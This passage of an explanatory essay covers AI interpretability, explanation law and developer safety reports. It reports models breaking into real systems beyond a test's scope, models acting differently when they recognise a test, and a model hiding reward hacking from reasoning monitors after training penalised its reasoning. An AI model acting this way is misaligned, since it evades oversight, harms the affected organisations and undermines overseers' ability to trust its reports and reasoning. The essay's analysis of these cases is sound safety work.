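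Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether the programs themselves were correct. These predictions carried over better to new problems, but largely because the predictors detected problems that the model tends to fail. They were much worse at identifying the correct program among several attempts at the same problem. A predictor can therefore score well overall by detecting difficult inputs, with little information about what happened on a particular attempt.

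Some apparent advantages of looking inside a model could also come from reading its outputs badly. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that answered "yes" whether or not a case was valid, but usually gave "yes" a larger lead over "no" when it was. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81% without using the model's internal activity. This problem matters for claims that a model knows more than its answers show, but it doesn't undermine Huang's comparison, because AUROC depends only on how a method ranks the answers, not on the threshold.

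Researchers are also trying to automate this kind of prediction. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained one network to compress a model's activity into a short list of concepts and another to answer questions about the model's behavior from that list. The system could detect, for example, when a model had used a secret hint. Like counterfactual simulation, it starts from activity that the model has already produced.

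In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) rate four families of methods by whether the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They find that none clearly meets all three standards and that attention patterns meet none. Their rating of attention patterns seems too harsh, because attention predicted the behavior of the bracket networks well. However, those networks were tiny, and Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of them.

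A contest announced in July 2026 is a harder test. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives entrants an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved correctly. Entrants must predict whether the model will still succeed after a specified kind of change to the problem, such as different side lengths for a triangle. Unlike Huang's method, the contest requires predictions about inputs other than the one the model has just answered.

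Štefánik and colleagues let entrants in their contest use weights, internal activity or output statistics, so methods that ignore the mechanism can compete directly with methods that try to find it. In their early trials with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of internal activity was right up to 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right up to 69%. Guessing would be right half the time. The trials were small enough that the difference between the probe and the classifier could be due to chance. They planned to publish the contest's results in December 2026.

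## What laws ask for and what developers of deployed systems report

Unlike entrants in the mathematics contest, who may inspect the model whose behavior they have to predict, a loan applicant usually can't inspect the bank's model. She therefore depends on what the law requires the bank to tell her.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people who are refused credit to the specific reasons since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a bank has to give the principal reasons, and these must be factors it actually considered. It can't just cite its internal policies or tell an applicant that her score was too low. However, the official commentary on the regulation lets the bank name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how or why it counted against her.

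The commentary also describes two ways to find the reasons when a bank uses a scoring system. The bank can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose the score is again income minus half of debt, in thousands of dollars, and approval takes 40 points. The averages here are made up:

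| | Income | Debt | Points from income | Points lost to debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 45 | 20 | 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Average of those who just passed | 55 | 28 | 55 | 14 | 41 |
| Average of all applicants | 46 | 8 | 46 | 4 | 42 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the refused applicant is 10 points behind on income and 4 points ahead on debt, so the bank would cite her income. Compared with all applicants, she is 1 point behind on income and 6 behind on debt, so the bank would mainly cite her debt. Both answers are contrastive explanations of the same refusal, and the bank may choose which comparison to use.

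Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) also concerns single decisions. It applies when an organization bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit scoring, and the decision significantly affects a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. For instance, the bank might have to tell the applicant whether a loan officer could have overruled the model. Neither a counterfactual explanation nor a complete account of the model's mechanism would include that information.

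Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Data protection law provides a similar right, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation. It suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

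Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of that system. Kästner and Crook argue that this takes detailed knowledge of how a network's parts work together. They ask what would happen if written labels could mislead an airport's weapons scanner, as they can mislead CLIP. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this weakness in CLIP.

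That is a good reason to want such knowledge, but the law probably requires less. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate" and doesn't mention mechanisms. Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions that include the system's level of accuracy. A provider could plausibly satisfy both articles with thorough test results and a list of known failures.

Under the 2024 text, Articles 14 and 86 were to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the following May negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. Article 86 is in another part but depends on the delayed rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful how much an applicant could get from it before December 2027.

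### Rates measured in tests

Developers of the largest language models publish long safety assessments, mostly about how a model tends to behave. The main evidence is usually how often the model did something in tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares how several models behaved as agents without the usual safeguards. Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than the others, but it refused malicious requests least often.

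Like the gardener's equation, such a rate can be a good basis for prediction while conditions stay similar. But it doesn't explain what gives the model the tendency, or when the tendency would change.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader argument. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is very unlikely. Misalignment means goals or tendencies that the developer didn't intend. To support the claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. None of this evidence requires knowing the mechanism that makes a model behave well.

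METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, although it redacted nothing. Reviewers working on these terms can find gaps in an argument, but not failures that the developer overlooked or left out.

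Some of the most informative cases came from outside the planned measurements. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions that went beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models were off.

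Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models may have attacked the real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. If so, these cases are weaker evidence about what the models would do if they knew a system was real.

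Anthropic's first search for such cases covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search missed. A later search started with about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no others as severe. These results suggest that such break-ins were rare in those records, but Anthropic's own model did much of the checking.

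Although the incidents were single events, they led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The company reported the change in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

### When a model suspects that it is in a test

A measured rate is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves 8% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests but in only 10% of real conversations, the two rates are

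$$\text{tests: } 0.1 \times 8\% = 0.8\% \qquad \text{use: } 0.9 \times 8\% = 7.2\%$$

The developer would measure one-ninth of the true rate, and more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. The suspicion changes the model's behavior, just as the year in the prompt did for the model that wrote secure code when the year was given as 2023 and vulnerable code when it was given as 2024.

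Something like this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recount that its rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers then found a direction *v* in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. In its simplest form, this kind of intervention replaces the activity *h* with

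$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha v$$

where *α* sets the strength. The rate of misalignment rose to about 8%.

This explanation contrasts two tendencies of one model and cites an internal difference. It shows that the clean test result depended on the signal, but it doesn't describe how the model recognizes a test or how that recognition changes its choices. The 8% may not be the rate in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly removed the problem.

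Anthropic has also tried to detect such suspicions by translating internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a piece of activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The pair scores better when the reconstruction is closer to the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down.

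The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward descriptions that a person would interpret correctly, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. An investigator can learn from a good description what information the model has at a particular point, but not the steps that produced or use that information.

When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, it had an investigator with interpretability tools review the test transcripts, and another model scored the results. The internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic doesn't report how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection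 is fair, because how serious any such percentage is depends on how large the choices were. An experiment like the one with Sonnet 4.5 would help more than another count of transcripts.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of AISI's test cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure is higher than the previous one but doesn't conflict with it, since a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

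### A penalty that reached a model's written reasoning

Developers train language models partly by rewarding good solutions, and a model may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as making faulty code pass its tests. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

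Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

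If the 26% rise reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, and there mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The fact to be explained is that mentions became rarer, the foil is that they stayed as common as before, and the difference between the runs is the penalty on the reasoning. This explains how the model acquired its tendency, just as the maker's heating and cooling explains how a glass became tough. It also supports a cautious forecast that a similar penalty would affect another model similarly. The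 forecast is cautious because Google analyzed one small existing run, which was not part of any production model, and compared it with only one other.

The comparison doesn't show what changed inside the model. The model may have learned to plan shortcuts without writing about them, or to describe them in words that Google didn't count as mentions. It may also have come to take some shortcuts by habit, without planning them. A monitor that reads the reasoning could still catch a shortcut described in unusual words, but it would need access to the model's internal activity to catch one planned silently. If the shortcut was a habit, even a monitor with that access might find no plan.

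### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey explains why Anthropic's interpretability team no longer concentrates on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now favors work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete understanding has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses monitors that build on such translations, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

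Lindsey's other reasons concern what the company needs to know. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic also has to investigate incidents like the break-ins, and Lindsey says these investigations often depend on finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation led to its decision. Those are questions about particular events, and an investigator can often make progress on them by changing one feature and seeing whether the model still acts the same way. But the team also wants to anticipate how training will affect future models, which is a question about capacities and tendencies.

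Nanda and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solutions they could measure. A critic in the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that much of the field no longer even aspires to work that could solve misalignment, and saw the change as another step away from such work, though a more principled one than other examples. They disagree mainly about what research is for. Someone who expects future models to fail in ways that no current test reveals has more reason to keep looking for complete explanations.

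Others doubt that the original goal is as hard as it seemed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, November 2026) summarizes two posts in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, maintains that single neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. When Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons also seemed to be active in one kind of context and for one reason, and automatically written descriptions helped predict when they would be active.

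These posts predate Lindsey's statement and don't answer it directly. They make the first step toward a complete explanation look easier, but researchers would still have to find out how the neurons work together. As testingthewaters points out, outsiders also can't tell whether the techniques would work on the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.
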